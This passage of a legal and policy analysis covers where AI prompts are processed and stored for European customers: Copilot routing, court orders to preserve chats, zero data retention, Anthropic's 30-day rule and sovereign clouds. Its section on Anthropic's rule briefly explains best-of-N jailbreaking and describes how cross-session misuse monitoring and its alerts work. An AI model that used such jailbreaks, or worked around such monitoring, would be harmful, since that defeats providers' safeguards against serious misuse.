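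The transfer rules therefore very probably apply to the exported logs. Even if nobody in America could identify staff or patients from these logs, that wouldn't excuse the hospital from telling them about the logs. schneider.im's claim that pseudonymised data always remain personal data is too broad after the ruling, but correct in this case.

It is harder to judge how sensitive the logs are, because Microsoft doesn't define "limited pseudonymized data" precisely. An older entry in its change log gives an example from another service, the identification number of a customer's test environment, which Microsoft stored in the United States. Similar records for Copilot might show when a particular account used the assistant. That reveals little about a patient with a broken hip, but it could reveal more about a ministry during a crisis.

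The prompt is the bigger exposure under flex routing. Microsoft promises to pseudonymise some of what it stores abroad, but the model there processes the doctor's question and the attached emails with the patient's name in them. *EDPS v SRB* would help the hospital more if the hospital removed the names itself and kept the key, since the model host might then hold no personal data. Copilot makes this difficult because it fetches emails and files from which nobody has removed the names.

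### Claude as a subprocessor

Microsoft added a second supplier of models to Copilot while it was loosening the boundary for peak hours. Copilot had relied on OpenAI's models until September 2025. The table covers Anthropic's Claude models from their arrival in Copilot.

| Date | Change | Default in the EU and EFTA |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Customers can use Claude under Anthropic's own terms | Off |
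| 7 January 2026 | Anthropic becomes Microsoft's subprocessor, with processing outside the boundary | Off |
| 4 May 2026 | A separate setting allows Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, still outside the boundary | On for customers that received the notice |
| 5 November 2026 | Microsoft announces that Claude will move inside the boundary by the end of the year | Off |
| 9 December 2026 | Date set for enabling Claude across Copilot | On unless an administrator has chosen otherwise |

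At first, Microsoft's data-residency commitments, audit requirements and data protection addendum did not apply when customers chose Claude, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025). Microsoft later made Anthropic a subprocessor, which restored the addendum and made Microsoft responsible for Anthropic's handling of the data, but did not move the computation to Europe. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, warned that subprocessor status might not be enough for some companies under the GDPR.

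The May setting is an exception to Microsoft's record of keeping Claude off in Europe. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces the notice, under which Claude would handle work in Excel and PowerPoint even if the customer had never enabled Anthropic generally. Microsoft also documents the setting as on for European tenants created after 25 March. According to the notice, the setting is separate from the general Anthropic switch, although schneider.im read that switch as a precondition, which would have made the new default harmless. Four days before the default took effect, *MC1296489* (2026) announced that Claude would be off by default in Europe for editing Word documents. A European hospital could therefore have had Claude on in Excel and off for editing in Word without anyone there choosing either setting.

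On 5 November Lamanna said that customers would no longer have to choose between Claude and Microsoft's regional commitments. He presented the move as giving customers a choice of models, since the best model for a task can change, and wrote that the setting was off by default in Europe. Within days Microsoft announced that the default would change. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Anthropic will stay off for customers who have explicitly disabled it, and administrators can still switch Claude off after 9 December.

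Microsoft is, however, retiring the option that confined Claude to the Office apps. According to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026), customers who had selected it will move to "All users" unless they act first. An administrator who allowed Claude for spreadsheets but kept it out of chat would then lose that limit.

For European customers, the new default is still easier to defend than the flex routing default, provided that Microsoft moves the processing on schedule, because prompts should stay in Europe. Britain lies outside the boundary, and Microsoft is turning Claude on there from the same date, with Anthropic processing the data in the United States, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*. A British hospital that keeps the default will therefore send prompts to the United States,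 while one in Munich should not. The boundary seems to have constrained Microsoft here.

A customer that wants Claude's processing to stay in Europe should turn off flex routing too, since Microsoft says that setting covers Copilot's language models generally. The customer should also follow the list of subprocessors, because a new one can change who handles a prompt. Microsoft automatically notifies administrators of Microsoft 365 tenants in the EEA and Britain when the list changes, but Azure customers have to sign up for the notices. Article 28 of the GDPR requires that customers be able to object to a new subprocessor.

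Moving Claude into the boundary does not change the exposure to American orders that a Microsoft manager acknowledged before the French Senate. The move also excludes Anthropic's advanced models with data retention, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Microsoft keeps off by default everywhere. If an administrator enables them, Anthropic stores the data itself, mostly for up to 30 days, and Microsoft's customer agreement no longer covers these models.

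## Stored prompts: the New York Times order and the 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5

Microsoft's terms for Copilot do not cover the copies that Anthropic keeps of prompts to Claude Fable 5. Courts and police can demand past prompts only if someone has kept them. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. In 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of prompts to its most capable models, even for customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention.

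### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence, partly to find people who had used it to get around a paywall. But OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, and API logs after 30 days.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang, who handled disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, 2025). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. A few days later Wang refused to reconsider. At a hearing on 27 May she said that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to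 Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

OpenAI then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025) that no evidence justified overriding the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he reasoned that the court could infer that some users delete chats because they have been infringing copyright. That is a weak reason to keep everyone's chats, since people also delete conversations about their health or their marriage. The law firm Duane Morris gives a better reason in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025): once a lawsuit begins, even short-lived data can affect whether the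 evidence is representative, and a sample without the deleted chats might be skewed.

The order affected some customers more than others. The table combines the list in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), by OpenAI's chief operating officer, with the scope of a later order to hand over chats.

| Product | Order to preserve, May to September 2025 | Later order to hand over a sample |
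|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team, since renamed Business | Covered | Excluded |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt | Excluded |
| API with normal retention | Covered | Excluded |
| API with zero data retention | Unaffected, because OpenAI had no copy | Excluded |

The order did not affect Enterprise or zero-retention customers, for different reasons. OpenAI did store Enterprise chats, and Wang confirmed at the May hearing that her order excluded them, but another judge could include them. OpenAI had no logs of zero-retention customers' prompts to preserve, so their protection did not depend on the judge.

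European users had no exemption while the order was in force. If a doctor in Munich had pasted a discharge letter into a personal ChatGPT account on 2 June 2025 and deleted the chat the next day, OpenAI would have had to keep it. When asked whether this violated the GDPR, OpenAI did not answer directly. It said it had to follow the law but was challenging the order because the demand did not meet its own privacy standards. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims, but it is doubtful that this exception covers every European user's chats in a dispute about newspaper articles.

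The parties settled the preservation dispute in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September. OpenAI also no longer had to hold data from requests that originated in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. This exemption depended on where the request came from, so it would not have covered a Munich doctor's ChatGPT conversations from a conference in Boston.

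The settlement also made an exception for accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had listed, most with names that suggest news sites. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving those accounts' output wherever the requests came from, and the list includes Irish, Spanish and British sites. In October 2025, when OpenAI last described the position, it still held some data from April to September of that year for everyone else outside Europe. It said that only a small legal and security team could access the data and that it was not giving the data to the Times.

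### The 20 million chat logs

The publishers separately asked to read chats. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later 20 million. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

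These dates show that the sample did not depend on the preservation order. OpenAI still had the chats in 2025 because users had never deleted them, or because it had kept them for some other reason. The May order quoted a remark from a January hearing that OpenAI was retaining "many, many billions" of conversations, so any particular chat probably had less than a 1% chance of being in the sample.

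OpenAI appealed in November 2025. Wang and the Times had both pointed out that Anthropic was willing to hand over five million conversations in its own copyright case, but OpenAI said this set no precedent. After the district judge ruled on the appeal, OpenAI complied. It first ran the chats through a process meant to remove or mask personal information, then gave the Times access under controls that prevent copying or printing anything not directly relevant. These measures greatly reduce the risk to most users, though removing names does not always make a medical text anonymous.

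The lawsuit continues, with filings as recently as October 2026 on whether training on articles is fair use. OpenAI presents the dispute over chats as an invasion of privacy by the Times, which is obviously in its interest. Still, the people whose chats OpenAI handed over had no part in the lawsuit, and a patient named in one of those chats would probably never learn that it was handed over.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

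Zero data retention is the most direct protection against orders like these. With it, OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the answer in its logs once the model has answered, and it ignores any instruction in the customer's code to store the exchange. Modified abuse monitoring, the weaker setting, still lets features save conversations.

Zero retention has gaps:

- **Features that need storage.** OpenAI may keep uploaded files, batch jobs, fine-tuning data and saved conversations even when zero retention is on. A hospital that uploads a year of letters as a batch gets no benefit from the setting.
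- **Short-lived copies.** If the software asks for an answer in the background, OpenAI writes the answer to disk for about ten minutes so that the software can collect it. It stores spoken answers for an hour. The encrypted cache on the GPU machine remains too.
- **Flagged images.** These remain an exception because American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material.
- **Safety exceptions.** OpenAI can withdraw the setting for particular models and then keep flagged content, an arrangement it calls Safety Retention.

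The provider still learns which account sent each request and when, and its classifiers can report the type of suspected misuse. During a crisis, a record of which ministry office used the model at three in the morning may itself be sensitive.

Zero retention is also only a promise about what happens after the model has read the prompt. The customer has to trust that the provider's software discards the text, which is no easier for an outsider to check than the location of a GPU.

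### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It classed both as "Covered Models", its term for models whose abilities create a higher risk of misuse, and required that every prompt and answer be kept for 30 days. The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The research firm Forrester noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

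Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse can be detected only by comparing requests over time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Each version may look like an odd but harmless question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions and accounts, and Anthropic later added that thieves had used stolen login details of its business customers.

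The rule changed little for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. It mattered to organisations with zero retention, which had to switch retention on to use the new models. Zero retention is not available in any workspace that has access to a Covered Model, so a hospital that enabled Fable in its main workspace would lose zero retention there for its other Claude models too. It is safer to use a separate workspace for Fable, or a separate subscription on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

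The company that holds the copy depends on how the customer buys the model:

- On Anthropic's own API, Anthropic holds it.
- On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic also holds it, despite the name.
- On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic says that the copy stays in AWS. It sits in whichever region ran the request.
- On Google's platform, it stays in Google's cloud.

An American warrant for the copy would go to Amazon in the Bedrock case and to Anthropic in the first two. The same courts can issue it in all three cases because the companies are all American.

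By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, so a court could order Anthropic to keep them longer, as Wang ordered OpenAI to do.

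Many customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because storing such data violated privacy rules, including the GDPR. The GDPR does not forbid a processor to store prompts for 30 days, but Anthropic keeps them for its own purpose, to protect against misuse of its models. A regulator could therefore decide that Anthropic is a controller of the stored prompts, and a hospital would then need its own legal basis for giving patient data to another controller. German rules on medical secrecy would make that difficult.

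### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed course on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 organisations, that still keeps prompts for monitoring but can store them in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or stolen login details, and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

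The system lets a customer store logs in its own account, encrypt them with its own keys, and have them reviewed without involving Anthropic employees, but the customer has to choose each option. A hospital that chose only the storage option would not have ruled out human review by Anthropic. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the hospital would pay its cloud company for the storage.

As the technology news site The Stack noted, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The hospital would therefore hold a month of prompts that zero retention would have erased, and German police, a patient's lawyer or a patient using the GDPR's right of access could ask for them. An American warrant to Anthropic would probably yield little, because Anthropic would not have the archive. A warrant to the cloud company would yield encrypted files, whose value to investigators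 would depend on whether that company could also use the key.

The change partly weakens Anthropic's original case. Safety still seems to need a record over time, but the model's developer evidently does not have to hold it. The drawback is that the customer becomes part of the safety system, so alerts may go to the wrong people if the attacker is one of its employees or a thief who controls its cloud account. Anthropic keeps some protection against this because its real-time classifiers still check all traffic and it can still suspend customers.

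As of December 2026, the position depends on the customer:

| Customer | What happens to prompts |
|---|---|
| Business customer using Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 on standard terms | A copy for at least 30 days |
| Eligible organisation with interim approval | Zero retention on these models, for its own internal applications and for a limited time |
| Organisation admitted to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A copy in its own cloud account, if it chooses that option |
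| Business customer using only other models, such as Claude Opus 5 | Whatever its existing settings and contract provide |

The interim approval does not extend to the Mythos models, and Anthropic can withdraw it, for example after misuse. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described a phased rollout at about the same time, so a hospital should not assume it has access until Anthropic or its cloud company confirms this. A hospital that only wants to summarise discharge letters can avoid the problem by using Opus 5.

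### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had announced its own answer two weeks before Anthropic's. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, agreed that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, and proposed looking for them without giving OpenAI's employees access to the content. It described two versions of this method, called Private Safety Processing. In one, prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, which was still in development, OpenAI stores them, but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's employees have no copy.

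When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full details. OpenAI can restrict the account based on the category and severity. If the customer thinks the alert is mistaken, it can choose to share the relevant text with OpenAI. For example, a hospital contesting a false alarm about a poisoning case might have to show OpenAI the patient's letter.

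The promise applies to OpenAI's employees but not to its software. The software has to read prompts to find patterns across them, so the customer's system must either let it decrypt the text or send it the text in readable form. OpenAI's machines handle plaintext when the model answers and again when the monitoring software checks the history. The customer can presumably cut off access for monitoring by withdrawing the key, but would then probably lose the service. Confidential computing is an attempt to protect the text while it is being processed.

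OpenAI's current API documentation also lists Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which stores encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and is accepted for European projects. Human reviewers may read these logs only if the law requires it. The documentation does not specify who holds the encryption keys. If only the customer had them, OpenAI could not conduct a legally required review alone, so the exception suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the logs. OpenAI can also move a customer from zero retention to this option after giving written notice. An American warrant would be far more useful against these logs than against an archive in the customer's own account.

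The table compares the arrangements by what would remain after a prompt has been answered.

| Arrangement | Where the copy is | Who controls the keys | What the provider's employees can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention | None, apart from the exceptions above | No stored copy | Flagged images |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure | The customer | Category and severity of alerts; flagged images |
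| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure | Probably OpenAI | Flagged images; other content only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, flagged content only | Probably OpenAI | Flagged content |
| Anthropic, 30-day rule | Anthropic, Amazon or Google, depending on the route | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own keys | Flagged content |
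| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options | The customer's cloud account | The customer | No content in routine review |

For a hospital in Munich, ordinary zero retention would leave the least for an American authority to collect from the model's developer, as long as the hospital avoids features that need storage. Arrangements that keep monitoring data under the customer's own control would leave almost as little, but they require the most technical work, and a village practice is unlikely to manage its own encryption keys.

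### Police demands and orders to start logging

American investigators already ask for chatbot records. The 2025 Homeland Security Investigations warrant, for example, sought one ChatGPT user's records. A warrant is narrower than the New York Times order to OpenAI in that it requires probable cause and must describe what it seeks. That order covered hundreds of millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything. It also applied to future records, while a prosecutor's preservation request covers only records that already exist.

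It is less clear whether a court could make a provider log prompts that it never stores. Wang's order only stopped OpenAI from destroying logs it was already creating, and it did not apply to zero-retention traffic.

A broader order has an older American precedent. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to preserve visitor data that existed for only some hours in a server's working memory. The site had deliberately kept no logs, and its server was in the Netherlands. The court treated data in memory as stored information that a party to a lawsuit could have to preserve. A plaintiff could argue the same about a prompt on a GPU machine.

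The comparison is limited because the visitor data were a few technical details per person, while the full text of every prompt to a large model host would be enormous and far more private. American judges must weigh the burden of a request against its value. The provider would also have to be a party to the case or receive a subpoena. A civil order to start logging zero-retention prompts is therefore possible but would be unusual, and a narrow order for one customer's account would be more likely to survive an appeal than a general one.

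The federal wiretap statute gives prosecutors a more direct route. A judge can authorise capturing communications as they arrive and require the provider's technical help, under stricter conditions than those for an ordinary search warrant. If a hosted model counts as a communication service, an order could make the provider copy one account's prompts from then on. A server in Frankfurt might protect the prompts a little, because the CLOUD Act extended providers' duties on stored data to foreign servers but did not extend the wiretap statute. A provider could therefore argue that an American judge has no power over a capture in Germany. The argument is uncertain, because American courts have held in telephone cases that an interception also takes place where the agents listen.

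For intelligence agencies, the obstacle is even smaller, because they can already use a Section 702 directive to collect a target's prompts as they arrive. A zero-retention contract would therefore give a defence ministry good protection against a newspaper's lawsuit but very little against the NSA.

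## The AWS European Sovereign Cloud and the EU's proposed cloud law

A zero-retention contract leaves an American operator in charge of the machines. Sovereign clouds are meant to remove that operator from the service, wholly or in part. In January 2026 Amazon opened one that it owns but only people in Europe run. In June the European Commission proposed a law that would determine which public bodies may use such a cloud.

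### Amazon's German companies

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened on 15 January 2026 with one region, in Brandenburg, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026). Smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal are to follow. Amazon set up four companies under German law to run it, which AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe as follows:

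- AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH is the parent of the other three.
- AWS European Sovereign Cloud Development Centre GmbH employs the people who run the services.
- Amazon Data Services European Sovereign Cloud GmbH owns and operates the infrastructure.
- Amazon European Sovereign Cloud Trust Services GmbH holds the certificates by which computers recognise the genuine service.

The Munich hospital would sign its contract with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL in Luxembourg, not with any of the four. The same company contracts with ordinary AWS customers in Europe. An addendum applies automatically and adds commitments on data location, governance and the handling of law enforcement requests.

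The sovereign cloud is fairly separate from the rest of AWS, with its own accounts, billing, domain name servers and security operations centre. European companies supply its network links. AWS says the sovereign cloud has no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU, and that only its operators in the EU can open customers' content and the metadata customers create. Everyone with day-to-day control lives in the EU, and AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens.

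American courts can subpoena American citizens and residents who live abroad, so requiring staff to be EU citizens makes it harder for those courts to reach an engineer directly. The rule doesn't help with engineers who are also American citizens, and it doesn't affect an order to Amazon itself.

Two managing directors lead the cloud. Stéphane Israël runs operations, and Stefan Hoechbauer handles governance and compliance while also heading AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. Amazon appointed an advisory board of five EU citizens. Three are Amazon employees, and the other two are Philippe Lavigne, a retired French general who held a senior NATO command, and Sinéad McSweeney, a former Twitter executive. The board has a legal duty to act in the sovereign cloud's interest, but its role is to advise the managing directors.

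Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, called the project "a tremendous advancement" in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) and said companies needed to know its limits.

The biggest limit follows from how AWS defines sovereignty, which leaves out whose courts have power over the cloud's owner. European governments worry about this most. Mustafa Isik, AWS's chief technologist for the sovereign cloud, divides sovereignty into two parts in a sponsored talk, Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026). Data sovereignty covers where data are and which operators can access them. Operational sovereignty covers whether the service keeps running in a crisis, and how independent and transparent it is.

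### What the separation means for AI models

In 2024, AWS published a list of initial services for the sovereign cloud that included Bedrock, its service for hosted models. Bedrock's models differ by region, so a model available in Frankfurt may not be available in Brandenburg.

The sovereign cloud's separation from the rest of AWS tends to narrow the choice of models. Ordinary AWS can spread requests for a model over several European regions, but sovereign cloud accounts do not work with those regions, so any model offered there has to run on GPUs inside the sovereign cloud. Amazon therefore needs enough chips in Brandenburg for every model it wants to sell there. A hospital that needs a particular model should check the sovereign cloud's own list before it moves anything, because moving means opening a new account and rebuilding the software there.

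A hospital could instead rent a computer through AWS's EC2 service and run a model whose weights are freely available. This may protect prompts better, because no AWS service would handle the letter as a prompt. AWS says that it built several services, including EC2, so that its own operators have no technical means of reading customers' data. Bedrock is not on AWS's list of these services. All EC2 machines in the sovereign cloud use Nitro, a combination of special hardware and software that shuts out AWS staff. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no mechanism that would let them in. The hospital would have to maintain the model itself and do without the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also still depend on Amazon for Nitro's updates.

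### European operators on American software

Three other clouds go further than Amazon's by having European owners. S3NS, which belongs mostly to the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, also runs Microsoft's software and serves German public bodies. In all three, a European company operates the machines, and the American company licenses the software and supplies updates.

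Microsoft also sells a sovereign version of its cloud. With Data Guardian, announced in June 2025, Microsoft staff in Europe approve and monitor any remote access by engineers outside Europe, and a tamper-evident log records that access.

| Cloud | Owner of the operating company | Software | Who runs it | Most direct route for an American order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon staff in the EU | A warrant served on Amazon |
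| Microsoft's European regions with Data Guardian | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft staff, with European approval of remote access | A warrant served on Microsoft |
| S3NS | Mostly Thales | Google | S3NS staff | Pressure on Google over updates |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft | Bleu staff | Pressure on Microsoft over updates |
| Delos | SAP | Microsoft | Delos staff | Pressure on Microsoft over updates |

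If American prosecutors served a warrant on Google for a patient's letter held at S3NS, Google could answer that it does not have the letter and cannot get it. This is a much stronger answer than Amazon could give. Operators such as S3NS still depend on their American suppliers, however. The US government could forbid Google or Microsoft to deliver updates, and a cloud becomes unsafe if it goes long without security fixes. An update could also contain a backdoor, so the operators need to inspect each one before installing it.

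Partner clouds can offer closed models too, if the developer agrees. SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that OpenAI's models would run on Delos for German public bodies, with a launch planned for 2026. Under this arrangement, a German company would run the machines that process prompts for an American company's models.

European ownership does not put a cloud entirely outside American law. AWS correctly points out that the CLOUD Act applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, and SAP, Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business there. Other countries can demand data too, as Canada did with an order against the French company OVHcloud.

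### Whether an American court could reach the subsidiary

Suppose the hospital runs its summaries in the Brandenburg region, a copy of the courier's discharge letter remains there, and prosecutors serve a warrant on Amazon in Seattle. Under the CLOUD Act, Amazon must produce the letter if it is within the company's "possession, custody, or control". Because a German subsidiary has the letter, the outcome depends on which test of control the court applies.

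Some American courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the material. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Seattle, took this view in *Citric Acid* in 1999, when it refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by a Swiss firm in the same international network. The American firm had no legal right to them. Amazon's position is weaker because it owns its German companies, whereas the two accounting firms were separately owned.

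German company law makes it weaker still. Amazon chose a GmbH, a type of company whose owners can give its managing directors binding instructions, whereas the board of a German stock corporation manages the company on its own responsibility. Amazon can promise not to give such instructions, and it says that internal agreements reinforce its commitments to customers, but an owner can often cancel agreements it has made.

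Amazon's best argument is that managing directors need not follow an instruction to break the law. If the GDPR forbids the disclosure, the German companies may refuse, and Amazon arguably has no legal right to the letter. An American judge might accept this, or might find that Amazon does control the letter, treat the German prohibition as a conflict of laws, and weigh it under comity.

A 1968 case points towards the second approach. The Second Circuit upheld a contempt ruling against First National City Bank, which had refused to produce records from its Frankfurt branch because of German bank secrecy. But the branch was part of the bank itself, and Amazon has more grounds to object because it uses a separate company with its own directors.

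Other courts, including those in New York, ask whether the company can obtain the material in practice. On that test, Amazon is in a better position than Microsoft was in the Dublin case, where staff in the United States could fetch the emails themselves. If the sovereign cloud's technical controls work as AWS describes, nobody in Seattle can fetch the letter. Amazon would have to ask its staff in Brandenburg, who could refuse.

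A prosecutor would reply that Amazon can replace managing directors who refuse to comply, and that it writes the cloud's software. Courts enforce orders by fining the company that received them. A company that could dismiss those directors would find it hard to show that it had done everything it could to comply.

No American court seems to have ruled on a structure like this one. Amazon would have arguments in court that Microsoft did not have in 2013, but it could still lose, so the four-company structure does not give customers certainty.

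### The Cologne opinion and Amazon's reply

The German interior ministry asked researchers at the University of Cologne how far American authorities can reach. They delivered their opinion in March 2025, according to ayedo's *US Access to Cloud Data*, a cloud vendor's blog post. For Section 702 of FISA, *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage* distinguishes three situations:

1. If a server is in the United States, Section 702 covers the data on it, whoever the customer is.
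2. If a server is elsewhere, the question is whether an American company can control it. A foreign subsidiary must therefore usually hand over data.
3. It is less clear whether the duty extends to the parent of a company that is subject to the law, or to its sister companies.

Amazon's sovereign cloud falls under the second point because its companies are foreign subsidiaries of an American group. The third point matters for Delos because SAP has a large American subsidiary, and someone might argue that American law reaches the German parent and its other companies through that subsidiary. The opinion leaves that question open, so American law might still reach Delos, but its legal position is better than that of Amazon's cloud.

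The opinion supports Stephen Vladeck's earlier advice to the German data protection authorities. Only American courts can settle the matter, and the court that supervises Section 702 works mostly in secret. The opinion also describes what agencies may do, not how often they do it.

BITMi, the association of medium-sized German IT companies, drew a broader conclusion in a press release that the vendor page *Data sovereignty with cloud software* reproduces. It said the opinion proved "once again" that data held by American companies and their European subsidiaries are not safe from American access, and it recommended European-owned and European-managed companies. BITMi's members include such companies, but the legal point about subsidiaries still holds, and the opinion supports its view that ownership matters more than server location.

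Apart from its record of not disclosing to the US government any business or government content stored outside the US, one of AWS's answers to these worries is that it can respond to legal requests only where it has the technical ability to do so. This is a strong answer for encrypted storage whose keys the customer holds, but a weaker one for a hosted model, which needs prompts in plaintext.

AWS also says that the CLOUD Act recognised providers' right to challenge orders that conflict with foreign law. This right is of limited use to a German hospital because its provider cannot file the Act's special motion.

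Finally, AWS notes that an executive order cannot create new law or contradict the CLOUD Act. But Congress has given the president broad powers to impose sanctions, which presidents use through executive orders. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court. AWS's point is therefore reassuring about demands for data, but much less so about a sudden loss of service.

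### What the Data Act already requires

The Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2025, already requires cloud companies to prepare for foreign governments' demands for non-personal data, such as a ministry's procurement plans or records of a hospital's medicine stock. Personal data, such as patient letters, remains under the GDPR.

Article 28 requires a provider to publish which jurisdiction the infrastructure behind each service is subject to, and to describe its measures against foreign government access that would conflict with European law. The provider's contracts must name the web page where customers can read this. The rule helps buyers less than it might because it covers the jurisdiction of the infrastructure but not of its owner. For a data centre in Brandenburg, a provider can truthfully answer "Germany" without mentioning that the owner has to obey US courts.

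Article 32 requires providers to take all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent such access. As under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. Where there is none and compliance would break European law, the provider may hand over data only under three conditions:

- The foreign system requires the order to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for instance by linking the data to particular suspects.
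- A court in that country can review the provider's objection.
- That court has the power to take account of the interests that European law protects.

The provider must then hand over only the minimum. It must also tell the customer first, unless the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary.

A warrant under the CLOUD Act probably meets the first two conditions, since a judge issues it on probable cause and the provider can ask the court to quash it. The third is doubtful for German data, because American judges apply comity at their discretion. For secret directives under Section 702, the first condition is also doubtful, because agencies choose the targets without a judge approving each one.

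The duty to prevent access goes further than Article 48. Amazon's separate companies, staff and accounts are the kind of measure Article 32 calls for. The Data Act does not say how much separation is enough, and each member state sets its own penalties for providers that fail to comply.

### Four levels of assurance

The European Commission says in a recital of its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), published on 3 June, that the special versions of services that cloud companies have launched "do not address the core sovereignty issues". It names two issues, the reach of foreign laws and the possible disruption of service.

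The proposal would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, with criteria listed in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). To qualify for a level, a provider must also meet all the requirements of the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed, if the provider shows that it has prevented foreign access and disruption | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
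| Staff | May be outside the EU | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer requires it | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Technical support | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from the EU | Only from the EU, by companies free of foreign control | As at level 3 |
| Software from outside the EU | Allowed | Allowed, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | As at level 2 | No foreign company may control its development |
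| Security certificate | None required, but state-of-the-art standards | At least "substantial" | At least "substantial" | "High" |
| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

Several products European customers use today would fail even Level 1. Customer data, including metadata and telemetry, must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. Microsoft's Copilot would fail with flex routing on by default. OpenAI's European region would also fail, because it lets account and usage data leave and counts Switzerland as Europe.

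Foreign-owned providers at levels 1 to 3 would also have to guarantee that no law in their home country makes them report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited those flaws. China has had such a law since 2021, so the clause would keep Chinese-owned clouds out of European public services even at the lowest level. American-owned clouds would generally meet the requirement.

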